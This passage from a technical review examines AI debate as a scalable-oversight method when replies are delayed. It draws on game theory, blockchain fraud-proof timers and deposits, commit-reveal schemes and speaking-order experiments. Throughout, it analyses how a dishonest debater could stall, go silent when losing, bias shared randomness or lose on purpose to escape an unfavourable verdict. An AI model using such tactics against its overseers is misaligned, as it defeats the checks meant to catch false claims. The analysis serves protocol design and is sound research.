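| Wait indefinitely | −0.6 | 0 | 0.80 |
| Silence concedes | −0.6 | −1 | 0.62 |
| No verdict | −0.6 | 0 | 0.72 |

Waiting is best for an honest Bob, but it lets a losing debater avoid losing by never answering. Treating silence as a concession prevents this, but it gives Alice a reason to make Bob late, for example by listing more papers than he can read before the cut-off. This rule is also the only one of the three that produces wrong verdicts when an honest Bob is late.

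The judge can close a stalled debate without a verdict and start again, but a losing debater can stall the new debate too. Closing without a verdict may also favor one side. If people act only on claims that have survived a debate, anyone who wants a true claim ignored can achieve that by preventing a verdict.

The penalty for silence can be a score v between 0 and −1. If Bob wins with probability q when he answers, stalling gives him a higher expected score when 2q − 1 is less than v. With v = −0.6, only a debater with less than a 20% chance of winning would stall, and the honest Bob would average 0.66. A harsher penalty deters more stalling but lowers the honest Bob's average further.

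Scoring rules from real debates raise the same problem. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), people debated questions about stories that the judge hadn't read. Each debater scored log₂(p), where p was the judge's final probability for that debater's answer, and tried to maximise their average score over many debates. The judge lost 0.05 points for each extra round, but debaters had no penalty for length, because the researchers didn't want to reward a losing debater for losing faster. Neither score took response time into account, so nobody lost points for a slow reply.

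Leaving unfinished debates out of such an average would reward a debater for stalling whenever they expected to score below it. If the average is −1, that includes any debate in which the judge seems likely to end below 50% for the debater's side. Recording an unfinished debate as 0 would be even worse, because 0 is the score for convincing the judge completely.

A judge may also draw conclusions from the delay. Michael and colleagues noticed that the dishonest debater often took longer, so they hid this clue by showing the judge the two latest speeches only after both had been submitted. Any rule that penalises the side whose speech is missing partly undoes this precaution, because it reveals who was slow.

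The judge could instead ignore the silence and rule on the arguments so far. The same experiment gives a rough idea of how much accuracy this might lose. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% of the time after questioning a single expert, who argued for the wrong answer half the time. In a third of the mistaken debate verdicts, the judge had stopped too soon, either after one round or just after a change of mind. These figures are for human debaters. With GPT-4 as the debater, accuracy did not differ between debate and a single expert.

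### Equilibrium under every scheduler

*Implementing Mediators with Asynchronous Cheap Talk* (Abraham, Dolev and colleagues, 2018) gives the most detailed theory of what happens when players can withhold messages. In its model, players exchange messages under a scheduler and then each make a move in an underlying game.

Checking for a Nash equilibrium means comparing expected payoffs, which requires a probability for every uncertain event, including delays. Abraham and colleagues consider delay probabilities notoriously hard to obtain, so they require an ex post equilibrium, a set of strategies that remains an equilibrium whatever the scheduler does.

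If strategies must form an equilibrium under every scheduler, no player's expected payoff can depend on the scheduler. Suppose Alice does better under a slow scheduler than under a prompt one. A third scheduler could be slow if Alice sends herself an empty message and prompt otherwise. Alice would gain by sending that message, so the original strategies were not an equilibrium under every scheduler.

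The proof applies to debate. Suppose a debater who stays silent past a cut-off concedes, and Bob has a valid objection. Bob wins if messages are prompt but loses to Alice if they are slow, so the concession rule fails the requirement. The waiting rule passes as long as both debaters eventually answer, because delay then affects only when the verdict arrives.

The theory allows an empty message to change the network's behaviour because the guarantee must cover every scheduler, including those that react to what players do. Players can pass detailed information even to a scheduler that can't read their messages, by varying how many empty ones they send. The theory therefore treats the scheduler and the dishonest players as one opponent. A practical counterpart would be the shared server mentioned earlier, where heavy use by Alice might slow Bob down.

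### Default moves, wills and punishments

Conversations in these games can fail to end in two ways. In deadlock, players wait indefinitely without making a move in the underlying game, as when the judge in a debate is waiting for Bob and he has crashed. In livelock, players keep talking without making a move, as when Bob keeps asking Alice to clarify her claim. Checking that Bob is still active would not detect the livelock.

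The two remedies introduced earlier are default moves, which the rules set, and wills, which are instructions the players leave. Abraham and colleagues think wills make sense if someone can be trusted to carry them out. If a malicious agent has kept another agent from moving in finite time, they think it is more reasonable not to assign the blocked agent a move afterwards.

Wills can also deter silence. A punishment strategy is a set of moves that leaves deviating players worse off than they would be in equilibrium, whatever they do in response. Honest players write these moves into their wills, so that anyone who causes a deadlock is punished. A default move works equally well if it is the punishment.

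The punishment has to be chosen carefully. In one of the paper's examples, every player gets 1 if all choose action 0 and 2 if all choose action 1. If enough of them choose a third action, the punishment, everyone gets 1.1. A trusted mediator tosses a fair coin to decide whether to tell all the players to take action 0 or action 1. They average 1.5 this way, so the threat of 1.1 looks sufficient.

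But this mediator first sends each player a hint that reveals nothing on its own, and two players who compare hints may work out the coin toss. If they learn that everyone is about to get 1, they stop sending messages because they prefer the punishment. This raises their average to (2 + 1.1) / 2 = 1.55. Abraham and colleagues fix this by having the mediator send essentially nothing except the final instruction.

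Debaters also get hints about their chances of winning. In the experiment by Michael and colleagues, the judge gave a probability for each answer every round, and the debaters could see it. Suppose a win is worth 1, a loss −1 and silence −0.6. If Bob starts with an even chance of winning, answering is worth 0 to him, so he has no reason to stall. If the judge's probability for his side falls to 10% and he takes that as his chance of winning, answering is worth −0.8 and silence is better. Hiding the judge's probabilities would help only partly, because debaters can often tell from the arguments that they are losing. If the penalty for silence is as large as a loss, stalling is not better than answering at any stage.

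### The price of doing without a mediator

The main theorems in this literature give conditions under which players can achieve by talking among themselves what they could achieve with a trusted mediator. The conditions depend on how many of the n players may deviate. The equilibrium must withstand coalitions of up to k players with known goals, meaning that no such coalition can profit by deviating together. It must also withstand up to t players with unknown goals, meaning that nothing they do harms the others. As an example of behaviour that a designer wouldn't predict, Abraham and colleagues cite the file-sharing network Gnutella, where 1% of the hosts that shared files supplied nearly half of all responses, even though sharing seemed to bring them disadvantages and no benefit.

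| Timing | Players needed | Extra conditions | Smallest n if k = t = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synchronous | n > 3k + 3t | None | 7 |
| Synchronous | n > 2k + 3t | Punishment, known goals | 6 |
| Asynchronous | n > 4k + 4t | None | 9 |
| Asynchronous | n > 3k + 3t | Small error allowed | 7 |
| Asynchronous | n > 3k + 4t | Punishment, known goals | 8 |
| Asynchronous | n > 2k + 3t | Stronger punishment, known goals, small error allowed | 6 |

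The asynchronous results that use a punishment need either wills or a default move that punishes, while the others hold with any default move. Two papers on lower bounds show that the basic figures are close to the best possible. *Lower Bounds on Implementing Robust and Resilient Mediators* (2007) covers the synchronous case. In *Lower Bounds Implementing Mediators in Asynchronous Systems*, Geffner and Halpern (2021) prove that some equilibria can't be achieved without a mediator if n is 4k + 4t or less.

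The extra k + t players are needed because a slow player can't be told from a silent one. With nine players, two of whom may be dishonest, the rest must be able to finish after hearing from only seven, since two may never speak. But the two missing players may be honest and slow, in which case both dishonest players are among the seven. The synchronous case also requires seven players. Geffner and Halpern point out that in asynchronous joint computation, the result ignores the inputs of the delayed honest players.

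### What carries over to a debate

The basic asynchronous bound for replacing a trusted mediator requires at least five players when k = 1 and t = 0. An ordinary debate has only two, but the bound does not apply because the judge already serves as the trusted mediator. The bounds become relevant if several untrusted agents have to produce the verdict among themselves, as on a panel.

A trusted judge still doesn't solve the problem of defaults, because even a trusted mediator can't tell a silent agent from a slow one. In the games that *Communication games, sequential equilibrium, and mediators* considers, a suitable punishment for never reporting makes reporting everyone's best choice. The corresponding rule for a debate is that silence should be penalized at least as heavily as losing.

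The theory includes no finite deadline for imposing that penalty. Its default moves apply only to players who have still not moved after an infinite history. A real judge has to apply the default after a finite wait, and may then penalise a debater whose answer is still on its way.

The mediator in Abraham and colleagues' proof with punishments stops waiting once it has complete reports from n − k − t players, and fills in arbitrary inputs for the rest. This may be acceptable in a vote, where each input is one of many, but in a debate between two agents, one of whom may be dishonest, it would mean ruling after hearing only one side.

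### Leaving a partial argument

A debater could also submit a fallback in advance for the judge to use if its answer doesn't arrive. In the eight-file example, Bob could deposit his own counts at the start. At each step, a simple program could then compare them with Alice's sub-totals and dispute a half where they differ, even if Bob lost his connection.

This is much harder for a literature review, because Bob can't prepare a reply to every list of papers Alice might give. In general, a complete will amounts to a copy of Bob, and running the copy takes as long as running Bob. Wills therefore protect better against outages than against slow reasoning.

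Bob could still send an early objection and replace it as he finds better ones, and the judge would use the latest one to arrive. If his early objection is to a sound paper, he may lose a debate that he would have won with more time, though under the concession rule he would certainly have lost it.

The protocol of Li and colleagues seems unusually well suited to a will, because an honest Bob picks sub-claims at random. Once someone has worked out the probabilities, a program could pick for him with the same chance of staying on a false sub-claim. The program couldn't easily object for him that the argument is too fragile, or replace a silent Alice, who has to produce the sub-claims. These uses of a will are inferences that Li and colleagues do not propose.

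A will has to stay sealed until the judge needs it. If Alice could read Bob's will before then, she would have the same advantage as if he had to choose first, and she would have a reason to make him late.

The judge should also treat the will exactly like an ordinary reply and let Alice respond to it. Bob then can't get a better verdict by stalling, since he could have sent the same text, though he may still benefit from the delay. However, an honest Bob who is still working when the judge opens his will loses whatever he would have added.

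## Deadlines, chess clocks and deposits

A judge who holds a debater's will needs a deadline to know when to open it. An asynchronous system has no known bound on message delay, so the deadline creates one by treating every later message as missing, although it doesn't make messages arrive sooner. A good time rule lets honest debaters finish almost every debate and gives dishonest ones little chance to delay the verdict.

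### Twenty moves in a hundred minutes

Suppose an honest debater has to make 20 moves, with independent, exponentially distributed delays that average 2 minutes each. The chance that a move takes more than t minutes is then e^(−t/2).

If the limit is 5 minutes per move, each move has a chance of 1 − e^(−2.5), or about 92%, of arriving in time. The chance that all 20 of the debater's moves arrive in time is about 18%.

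A chess clock gives the debater 100 minutes for the whole debate and runs only on their turn. The honest debater's 20 moves take 40 minutes on average. The chance that they take more than 100 minutes equals the chance that a Poisson variable with mean 50 is below 20, which is about one in two million. A dishonest debater gets no extra time in total, because 20 separate limits of 5 minutes also add up to 100 minutes.

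A designer could use this advantage to get faster verdicts. With a per-move limit, the honest debater would need about 15 minutes per move to finish 99% of debates, and a dishonest debater could then waste five hours. A pool of 64 minutes also lets the honest debater finish 99% of debates, but a dishonest debater can waste at most 64 minutes.

Pooling works because quick moves leave time for slow ones. It helps less when all the moves are slow or when a single delay can use up the pool.

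| Delays on the honest side | Finishes with 5 minutes per move | Finishes with 100 minutes in total |
|---|---|---|
| Independent, exponential, mean 2 minutes | 18% | Over 99.99% |
| The same, but a busy server doubles every delay | 0.1% | 87% |
| The same, but a busy server triples every delay | Almost never | 24% |
| The same, plus one 30-minute outage | Never | 99.8% |
| The same, plus one 60-minute outage | Never | 53% |
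| Independent, heavy-tailed, mean 2 minutes | 37% | At most 98.9% |

The pool has about an hour to spare, so it easily absorbs half-hour outages but only about half of hour-long ones. The vendor disruptions Wu counted all lasted at least an hour, so a pool of this size would often be too small.

In the last row, the chance that a delay exceeds t minutes is (2/(3t))^1.5 for any t above two thirds of a minute. The average delay is still 2 minutes, but very long delays are much more common. The per-move limit does better than before because most moves are quicker. But about one debate in ninety contains a single delay of more than 100 minutes, so the pool fails at least 20,000 times as often as it did with exponential delays.

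Real delays may have heavier tails than either distribution. The 99th percentile is about 7 times the median for the exponential distribution and 14 times for the heavy-tailed one, but it was about 70 times the median in Zhu and colleagues' trace of coding agents.

A pool also lets a debater use up the opponent's time. If Alice's list of papers takes Bob an hour to read, he has only 40 minutes left for the rest of the debate. A cap on the length of each message would limit this.

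### What the clock should measure

A judge could limit how many tokens (fragments of text) an agent generates instead of how many minutes it takes. Unlike a time limit, a token limit is equally strict on a busy server and an idle one. But an agent that has crashed or is waiting for a tool generates no tokens, so a token limit can't end the wait.

Limits on turns have the same weakness. They stop Bob from asking for clarification forever, but they don't make him take his next turn. A protocol could combine a fairly strict token limit, to keep the amount of work equal, with a generous clock, to guarantee that the debate ends.

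A clock also needs an agreed rule for when a message counts as sent. If the judge uses the time of arrival, Bob loses time to network delays. If the judge trusts the time Bob writes on the message, Bob can backdate it. A trusted timestamping service avoids both problems. Bob sends the service a hash of his message, which is a short fingerprint that he couldn't later match with a different message. The service signs the hash together with the time, so the judge can accept a message that arrives late if it was stamped before the deadline.

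This brings back some of the original problem, because the judge has to wait for stamped messages that are still on their way. Bob also can't get a stamp if he can't reach the service.

### Disputes about a computation

Blockchains already use a procedure closely related to debate with clocks. Ethereum is a public ledger that many computers maintain together. It can also run small programs, but running a large one there would be very expensive. An optimistic rollup such as Arbitrum therefore processes transactions elsewhere and posts the result on Ethereum, where it becomes final unless someone disputes it within a set period. A fraud proof is the procedure for settling such a dispute. The three leading rollups secured over $30 billion in February 2025 (Berger, Felten and colleagues, 2025, *Economic Censorship Games in Fraud Proofs*).

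The parties play the same halving game as with the eight files, but on a computation. The sub-claims state what the computer's memory should contain at each midpoint, and a referee program on Ethereum checks the last remaining step. A trillion-step computation takes about forty halvings.

The original Arbitrum protocol gave each party a chess clock. *BoLD* (Alvarez, Arneson and colleagues, 2024) explains that the clock must allow time for an honest party to make all its moves, typically several hours, and for censorship, in which an attacker keeps honest moves off the ledger for a while. The paper estimates that an attacker could manage at most about a week of censorship in total, so nearly all of the allowance is for censorship. The sum of the two times is called the challenge period.

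The one-week figure depends on how quickly people would respond to an attack. Arbitrum's *bold economics of disputes* describes a week as the longest an attacker could delay Ethereum before the community stepped in. Berger and colleagues explain that the community would step in by splitting off a new version of the chain. Arbitrum's technical guide, *BoLD*, gives 6.4 days as the period in use and notes that Arbitrum's governing body can change it.

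Pooling each party's time into one budget matters a lot when allowances are this long. If each party had 20 moves and every move had its own one-week deadline, a dishonest party could delay the result by 20 weeks, even if the honest side always answered at once. With a one-week chess clock covering all its moves, it can delay the result by only one week. Censorship of the honest side can add another week, so a dispute between two parties takes at most two challenge periods.

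### The delay attack

Anyone can join a dispute in an open system, and one attacker can join under many names. The attacker has to put down a deposit for each name and forfeits it if that name loses. In the original Arbitrum protocol, each party could take part in only one dispute at a time, so an attacker could build a queue of disputes.

Suppose the attacker pays deposits for ten parties, one backing a false result and nine backing the true one. If the attacker can control the order of transactions, it can make the false party face the other nine before it faces anyone honest. Each of the nine runs down its clock and then loses on purpose. Alvarez and colleagues calculate a delay of roughly two challenge periods per deposit, or about 20 weeks in this example. Arbitrum dealt with this by allowing only approved parties to take part.

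The confederates commit only to the final answer, so they can back the true result and still lose by stating a false midpoint and failing to defend it. Honest parties can't rely on them, so each must put down its own deposit and fight its own disputes.

Running every dispute at once would remove the queue, but it would be expensive. Five honest parties and ten attackers would have fifty disputes, one for each pairing of an honest party with an attacker.

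### BoLD's timers

BoLD, a protocol from Arbitrum's developer Offchain Labs, makes each party commit at the start to every intermediate state of the computation. Parties commit using a Merkle tree, a structure of hashes that summarises a long list in one short value and lets anyone check a single entry. A party that has committed to the true history can make only true moves, so it can't lose on purpose, and anyone can make its next move for it. The honest side therefore needs only one deposit for the true claim, and all disputes can run at once.

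BoLD replaces the clock for each party with a timer for each claim, including the smaller claims made by halving larger ones. A timer runs while no rival claim exists. A claim's total is the time on its own timer plus the lower of its two halves' totals, because a claim is false if either half is false. If someone proves a claim that covers a single step, BoLD sets its timer to infinity. A top-level claim wins when its total reaches a threshold.

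For example, suppose a true claim stands for one day before a rival appears, and the honest side promptly splits it into halves. If the attacker then does nothing for six days, neither half has a rival, and the original claim's total is 1 + 6 = 7 days. If the attacker instead splits its own claim, one of the halves gets a rival. The honest side then splits that half, and new timers start.

This limits the delay. The true claim accumulates time while the honest side is up to date with its moves. A false claim accumulates time only while an honest reply is late, and honest replies can be late by at most one challenge period in total. After two challenge periods, the true claim has therefore accumulated at least one. Alvarez and colleagues give two challenge periods as the maximum length of a dispute, however many false claims there are. Without censorship, a dispute takes about one.

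Speed is expensive for the honest side because it has to answer every false claim at the same time. The honest side's costs grow in proportion to what the attacker spends. Alvarez and colleagues say that realistic settings can make the attacker spend ten times as much as the honest side, but an attacker with more than ten times the honest side's funds could still exhaust them.

### Dave's budget for the whole dispute

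*Dave* (Nehab, Coutinho de Paula and Teixeira, 2024) handles the same attack differently, by counting the week of possible censorship once for the entire dispute. In an ordinary tournament, the chess clock in every match has to allow for a week of censorship, although the attacker can censor for only one week in total.

Under the recommended settings, Dave sorts claims into groups of up to four. Each claim plays every other claim in its group at the same time, and a round lasts 18 hours. Each side of a match has nine hours on its clock, one for its moves and eight as a margin for censorship. An attacker has to block the honest side for at least eight hours to make it run out of time.

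When a claim fails to win its group, Dave records the failure but keeps the claim in the dispute, because the referee can't tell whether its defenders refused to answer or an attacker blocked them. A week contains 21 eight-hour periods, so censorship can't account for more than 21 failures. Dave eliminates a claim when it reaches 21 failures, on the grounds that its defenders must have let the clock run out on purpose.

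Dave also matches claims against others with similar numbers of failures, which stops an attacker from repeatedly sacrificing the same claims to keep others at zero failures. Nehab and colleagues prove that the number of rounds grows only logarithmically with the number of claims.

The paper promises a verdict within two to five challenge periods, but its detailed results for the recommended settings are less favourable. With 16 false claims, the worst case is about 22 days without censorship and 37 with it. With about four billion, these figures rise to 43 and 58 days. A proposed variant would cut the worst case to between 12 and 32 days, but the paper does not prove a bound for it. All these times assume that the attacker uses the most effective delaying strategy that a computer search found in smaller disputes.

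Nehab and colleagues also compare the cost of resisting an attacker willing to lose 3 million ether, Ethereum's currency. PRT is an earlier tournament protocol from Cartesi, the project behind Dave. Single-level BoLD would need an impractical amount of hashing, so the version intended for use first narrows a dispute to a stretch of computation, then opens a finer dispute within it.

| Protocol | Honest side's deposits (ether) | Honest side's expenses (ether) | Delay |
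|---|---|---|---|
| Dave | 3 | 7 | 5 weeks |
| PRT, one level | 1 | 1 | 22 weeks |
| BoLD, one level | 1,000 | 3,000 | 1 week |
| BoLD, three levels | 3,600 | 461,539 | 1 week |

The honest side gets this money back after it wins, but it must have the money during the dispute. Dave needs far less money but takes longer. The two projects compete, and each paper's comparison favours its own design. Alvarez and colleagues, for instance, calculate that four false claims per tournament could make a three-level version of PRT run for 27 weeks. But both papers say that answering every challenge at once is faster than running a tournament and takes more money.

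### How much it costs to buy delay

The protocols above assume a limit on censorship. Berger and colleagues ask how much censorship would cost an attacker. Ethereum adds transactions in blocks, and a proposer decides which transactions go in each block. An attacker can bribe the proposer to leave out the defender's move.

In the basic model, the dispute lasts T blocks, and the defender has to get N moves included, at most one per block. The defender has a budget of D and the attacker has a budget of A. The defender bids first for each block. The attacker sees the bid and decides whether to match it, and a match wins the block. Whoever wins the block pays their own bid, and the loser pays nothing. The defender needs N blocks to win the game, and the attacker needs T − N + 1, which leaves too few for the defender.

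The theorem is that the attacker can force a win if and only if

A ≥ D(T − N + 1)/N.

The proof gives each player a simple strategy based on the amount D/N, the defender's budget per move.

First, suppose A is less than D(T − N + 1)/N. The defender offers D/N for every block, which she can afford until she has won N of them. To win the game, the attacker has to win T − N + 1 blocks, paying at least D/N for each and at least D(T − N + 1)/N in total. This is more than A, so the attacker runs out of money and the defender wins.

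Now suppose A is at least D(T − N + 1)/N. The attacker matches every offer of D/N or less and lets the defender have every block for which she offers more. Winning N blocks would require the defender to pay more than D in total, so she wins at most N − 1. The attacker can therefore win T − N + 1 blocks, paying at most D/N for each, which is within the budget A. This completes the proof.

If T = 50,000, roughly a week of Ethereum blocks, and N = 60, the ratio is 49,941/60, so the attacker needs about 832 times the defender's budget. The defender's advantage comes from spare time. If the dispute lasted only 60 blocks and she needed every one, an attacker with a sixtieth of her budget could win by blocking one move. With T at 50,000, halving the number of moves to 30 would roughly double the ratio, to 1,666.

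Some proposers don't take bribes and include the transactions that pay the highest fees. To keep a move out of such a block, the attacker has to fill the rest of the block with transactions that pay at least the same rate. If the move takes up 1% of the block, this costs 99 times the defender's offer. Berger and colleagues cite an estimate that about 2% of proposers behave this way. Their bounds for this version of the game put the ratio in the example between 2,369 and 2,466, so these proposers nearly triple the cost of the attack.

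The closest parallel in AI debate would be an opponent who buys up capacity on a shared model server. If Bob needs 20 of 100 one-minute slots, the formula gives a ratio of about 4. With 1,000 slots, it gives 49. This is an analogy, since model servers don't usually auction each slot, but it suggests that a debate with few moves and plenty of spare time is harder to disrupt.

### Deposits

A clock limits how long a dishonest party can stall, and a deposit makes stalling expensive. In the rollup protocols, the losers' deposits can also reimburse the honest side. An AI model has no money, so its operator would have to pay the deposit. During training, the penalty for silence discussed earlier could deter stalling instead.

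A deposit deters stalling only if it is worth more than the delay is worth to the staller. But honest debaters also forfeit it if they run out of time. Suppose it takes a deposit of 10 to deter stalling. In the 20-move example, the honest debater misses at least one five-minute limit in 82% of debates, and so would lose an average of 8.2 per debate. With the 100-minute pool, the expected loss is almost nothing, but it rises to 7.6 if a busy server triples every delay. Large deposits are therefore reasonable only where honest debaters rarely run out of time. Elsewhere, slow but honest agents might refuse to take part.

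Deposits can also exclude the honest side. If defending a true claim requires a new deposit for every challenge, an attacker can keep challenging until the defender can't pay. *BATTLE for Bitcoin* (2025) keeps the honest side's deposits constant by using the rewards from one round to fund the next. The number of simultaneous disputes typically doubles each round, so ten rounds starting from a single dispute would handle about 1,000 challengers.

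None of these incentives work if nobody checks the original claim. *Looking for Attention* (2025) notes that fraud proofs depend on at least one honest, diligent participant watching and ready to start a dispute. When disputes are rare, participants may be tempted to stop watching. A debate with an assigned opponent partly avoids this problem because Bob doesn't have to notice the claim on his own.

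### Disputes about machine learning

*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to machine-learning programs. A client pays two or more providers to run the same training job. If their results differ, a referee with little computing power determines which provider is wrong. The accepted result is correct if at least one provider is honest, but if all of them are dishonest, the referee still accepts one of the false results.

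In the dispute, the providers first compare hashes of saved checkpoints to find the first training step where their results differ. They then compare hashes within that step to find the first operation, such as a matrix multiplication, on which they disagree. The referee has to redo at most that one operation.

This requires honest providers to get bit-for-bit identical results. Ordinary hardware doesn't guarantee that, because chips can add numbers in different orders, which affects the rounding. Arun and colleagues wrote a software library that fixes the order. For a Llama model with a billion parameters, it added 67% to training time on an A100 chip with 40 GB of memory and 374% on a smaller T4 chip.

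An honest provider in Verde can take a long time to make a move, because it doesn't save every training step and has to rerun part of the job to answer more detailed questions. With 20 checkpoints at each level, the reruns add up to less than 6% of the original job. If the job took 30 days, the first rerun would take 36 hours, the next under two hours and the one after that about five minutes. A chess clock suits this pattern much better than a single limit per move, which would have to be at least 36 hours even though most moves need far less.

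The Verde paper, however, gives no deadline for the messages the referee expects from both providers at each stage, and no rule for a provider that stops answering. Verde's guarantee therefore assumes that both providers respond. Without a rule for silence, a dishonest provider could avoid losing by going silent just before the referee reached its error. Counting silence as a loss would prevent this, but the deadline would have to leave honest providers enough time for their reruns. Arun and colleagues suggest BoLD as a possible model for incentives but leave that for future work.

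### Where the comparison with debate breaks down

In a fraud proof, the referee checks the last step exactly, so an honest party that answers in time wins every dispute. But AI and human judges make mistakes. In the human debates that Michael and colleagues studied, judges were right 84% of the time. At that accuracy, a true claim would survive eight separate challenges only 25% of the time if the errors were independent. An attacker could therefore win by challenging often enough.

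Counting failures, as Dave does, might help here. A true claim that loses 16% of its matches would accumulate failures much more slowly than a false claim that loses most of them. This wouldn't help if the judge fell for the same misleading argument every time.

BoLD and Dave also depend on a computation having only one correct history. Anyone can compute it, commit to it and take over from a defender who drops out. But two honest debaters may defend the same conclusion with different arguments, and may not be able to continue each other's. In an open debate with several critics, an attacker could also join the honest side, argue badly and slowly, and lose on purpose. BoLD prevents this with commitments to a full history, but arguments in ordinary language have no obvious equivalent.

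Time is also easier to measure on a blockchain. Every party sees the same sequence of blocks, and the block that contains a move determines its time. Debaters that run on different companies' servers have no such shared record unless the judge or a timestamping service keeps one.

The largest difference is that the honest side's delays are easier to predict in a rollup than in an AI debate. A rollup's designers know roughly how long each move takes to compute, and they add a week for interference. An honest debater may need ten seconds to find a flaw in one argument and several hours for the next, and nobody knows in advance which. The overseer has to set the clock from past delays, which may come from easier questions.

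## Speaking order when replies arrive at different times

A clock limits how long each debater can take, but it doesn't determine whose message the opponent and the judge read first. In a sequential round, Bob reads Alice's new message before he writes his own. In a simultaneous round, neither debater sees the other's new message until both have written theirs. A system can also publish messages as they arrive. The order then depends on latency, which gives debaters a reason to hurry or stall.

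### Holding messages until both are in

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, define turns as simultaneous when each debater can read only the transcript of earlier rounds. The definition doesn't mention when arguments are sent, so if Alice sends hers at noon and Bob sends his at ten in the evening, the round is still simultaneous as long as he couldn't read hers first. If both send at noon but Bob had access to Alice's draft, the round isn't simultaneous.

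A judge can therefore keep a round simultaneous at any latency by holding the first message until the second arrives and then releasing both. As in alternating debate, a delay changes neither message, so the judge receives the same transcript. This is also an inference from the definitions.

The table compares the waits if each debater's delay is exponentially distributed with an average of 2 minutes, as in the chess-clock example.

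| Arrangement | What Bob can read before he replies | Average wait for both messages |
|---|---|---|
| Sequential | Alice's new message | 4 minutes |
| Simultaneous, messages held | Earlier rounds only | 3 minutes |
| Published on arrival | Alice's new message, if she finishes first | 3 minutes, if nobody stalls |

Holding messages is faster than taking turns because both debaters work at once, but the quicker message sits unread for 2 minutes on average. If Bob averages 20 minutes and Alice 2, the judge waits about 20 minutes for both messages, only slightly less than the 22 minutes needed when they take turns.

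The judge has to keep the first message sealed while the other side may still answer. If Bob misses a deadline and gets an extension, releasing Alice's message before he answers would make the round sequential. The judge should also not tell Bob that Alice has finished, since a quick answer may be a clue to what she wrote.

When debaters take turns simultaneously, neither can answer the other's final message, so each can save a misleading claim for the end. In a sequential debate, only the second speaker can do this.

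### Commit and reveal

Holding messages requires someone whom both sides trust not to leak them. If there is nobody like that, the debaters can use a commit-reveal scheme:

1. Alice writes her message, adds her name and a long random number, and sends Bob a hash of the whole text.
2. Bob does the same.
3. Once each has the other's hash, they send each other the full texts.
4. Each side hashes the text it has received and checks that the result matches the earlier hash.

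The hash commits Alice to her message without showing it to Bob. The random number prevents guessing when there are few possible messages. Without it, if Bob could only say "first half" or "second half", Alice could hash both phrases and see which one matched Bob's hash. The name stops Bob from copying Alice's hash and later passing off her message as his own.

Neither side can change its message after the second step, but either can refuse to reveal it. Suppose Alice and Bob use the scheme to toss a coin. Each commits to 0 or 1, and Alice wins if the two numbers are the same. Bob reveals first, so Alice knows the result before he does. If she has lost, she stops responding. If Bob then tosses a coin by himself to replace the missing result, Alice wins the first toss half the time and the second in half of the remaining cases, or 75% in total. If they instead restart the procedure whenever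 she stops responding, she can repeat this until she wins.

Cleve (1986), in *Limits on the Security of Coin Flips When Half the Processors Are Faulty*, proved that two parties can't eliminate this problem by redesigning the exchange. In any protocol with r rounds, one party can shift the result by at least a constant divided by r, just by stopping early. This holds even in a synchronous system, where the other party knows at once that the first has stopped.

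The proof uses the result each party would report if the other stopped. Before the parties exchange messages, these fallback results are independent, so they agree only half the time. By the end they always agree, so at some step over the r rounds, the probability of agreement must rise by at least a constant divided by r. At that step, one party knows something about the result that the other's fallback doesn't yet reflect, and it can stop if the result looks unfavorable. More rounds reduce the guaranteed advantage but add opportunities for delay.

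Fair exchange has a similar difficulty. When two people swap a payment for a signed contract, whoever sends first risks getting nothing back. The usual solution is a trusted third party, who may step in only if one of them stops cooperating.

Cleve's theorem assumes that when one party quits, the other must still produce a fair result. A debate has a judge, who can rule against anyone who doesn't reveal, so refusing is no better than losing. Honest debaters could again lose because their messages are late, but that risk should be smaller here. Revealing a finished message takes no thought, so most of the delay comes from the network or an outage. The deadline for revealing can therefore be much tighter than the one for writing an argument.

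The version of doubly-efficient debate for uncertain human judgments needs both debaters to contribute to a random number at every step. If they did this by commit-reveal and drew again whenever a reveal was missing, a dishonest Alice could bias thousands of steps in her favour. A trusted judge could prevent this by supplying the random numbers, as long as Alice states each probability before the judge supplies the number.

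### What hidden moves let a judge decide

Some protocols stop working if both debaters move at the same time. If Bob had to choose a half in the eight-file example without seeing Alice's sub-totals, she could put the whole error in one half at random. He would have an even chance of picking the false half at each of the three steps, so he would catch her one time in eight instead of every time. With a million files and twenty halvings, he would catch her about once in a million debates.

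In other games, secrecy lets the judge decide more problems. In what complexity theorists call refereed games, two opponents with unlimited computing power try to persuade a referee who has only polynomial time and can toss coins. One argues for yes and the other for no. The referee can decide a problem if the side with the right answer has a strategy that wins with probability at least two thirds, whatever the other side does. When all messages and coin tosses are public, these games decide exactly the problems in PSPACE, as the original debate game does.

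*Making Games Short* (Feige and Kilian, 1997) studies referees who question each player privately, so neither sees the other's questions or answers. The referee can decide every problem in PSPACE in one round, sending each player a question and getting an answer back. With polynomially many rounds, the referee can decide every problem in EXPTIME, the class of problems solvable in exponential time. An earlier upper bound shows that the referee can't decide any others. EXPTIME contains PSPACE and is probably larger, though this is unproven.

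The one-round result is appealing when replies are slow, because the referee waits only once, for the slower of two answers. But besides holding messages, the referee must hide part of what it asks, and the honest player may need a randomised strategy. The theorem also doesn't limit how much computation the honest player has to do, which is the main concern of doubly-efficient debate. It doesn't show how a person could settle a dispute about a literature review in a single round.

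### Experiments on speaking order

For human judges, the largest reported effect favours the first speaker. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), 369 people each read an AI-written debate about a detective story. One side accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect, and each gave three speeches. People identified the culprit 63% of the time when the correct side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. The study mainly tested rhetorical tricks such as jargon and padding, which moved verdicts by an average of 8.6 percentage points. The gap between the two orders was wider in the debates without these tricks (75% against 32%), although only 72 people judged them.

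The second speaker had almost no extra information in these debates. Both sides were instructed in their prompts not to answer each other in their main arguments, and each rebuttal responded to a fixed outline of the opposing case instead of its wording. Any order effect would therefore come mostly from the order in which people read the speeches.

But the design can't separate the effect of order from the effect of the story. There were only four stories, and in each one the same side always spoke first. Among participants who explained their verdicts, accuracy was 72% and 66% in the two stories where the correct side spoke first, and 51% and 29% in the other two. If order made no difference and some stories were easier than others, the two easiest would both have the correct side first one time in six. Four stories are too few for balancing the order across them to rule out confounding,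 although Liu and colleagues say it does. They calculated their p-value of less than 0.001 by treating each participant as independent evidence, so it doesn't reflect how few stories there were.

Six language models judged the same four debates without the tricks and sided with the first speaker in 9 of 24 verdicts (38%), while people did so 71% of the time. The models were right in 5 of 12 verdicts when the correct side spoke first and 8 of 12 when it spoke second. People and models may respond to order differently, or different stories may be difficult for each. Running each story in both orders would help distinguish these explanations.

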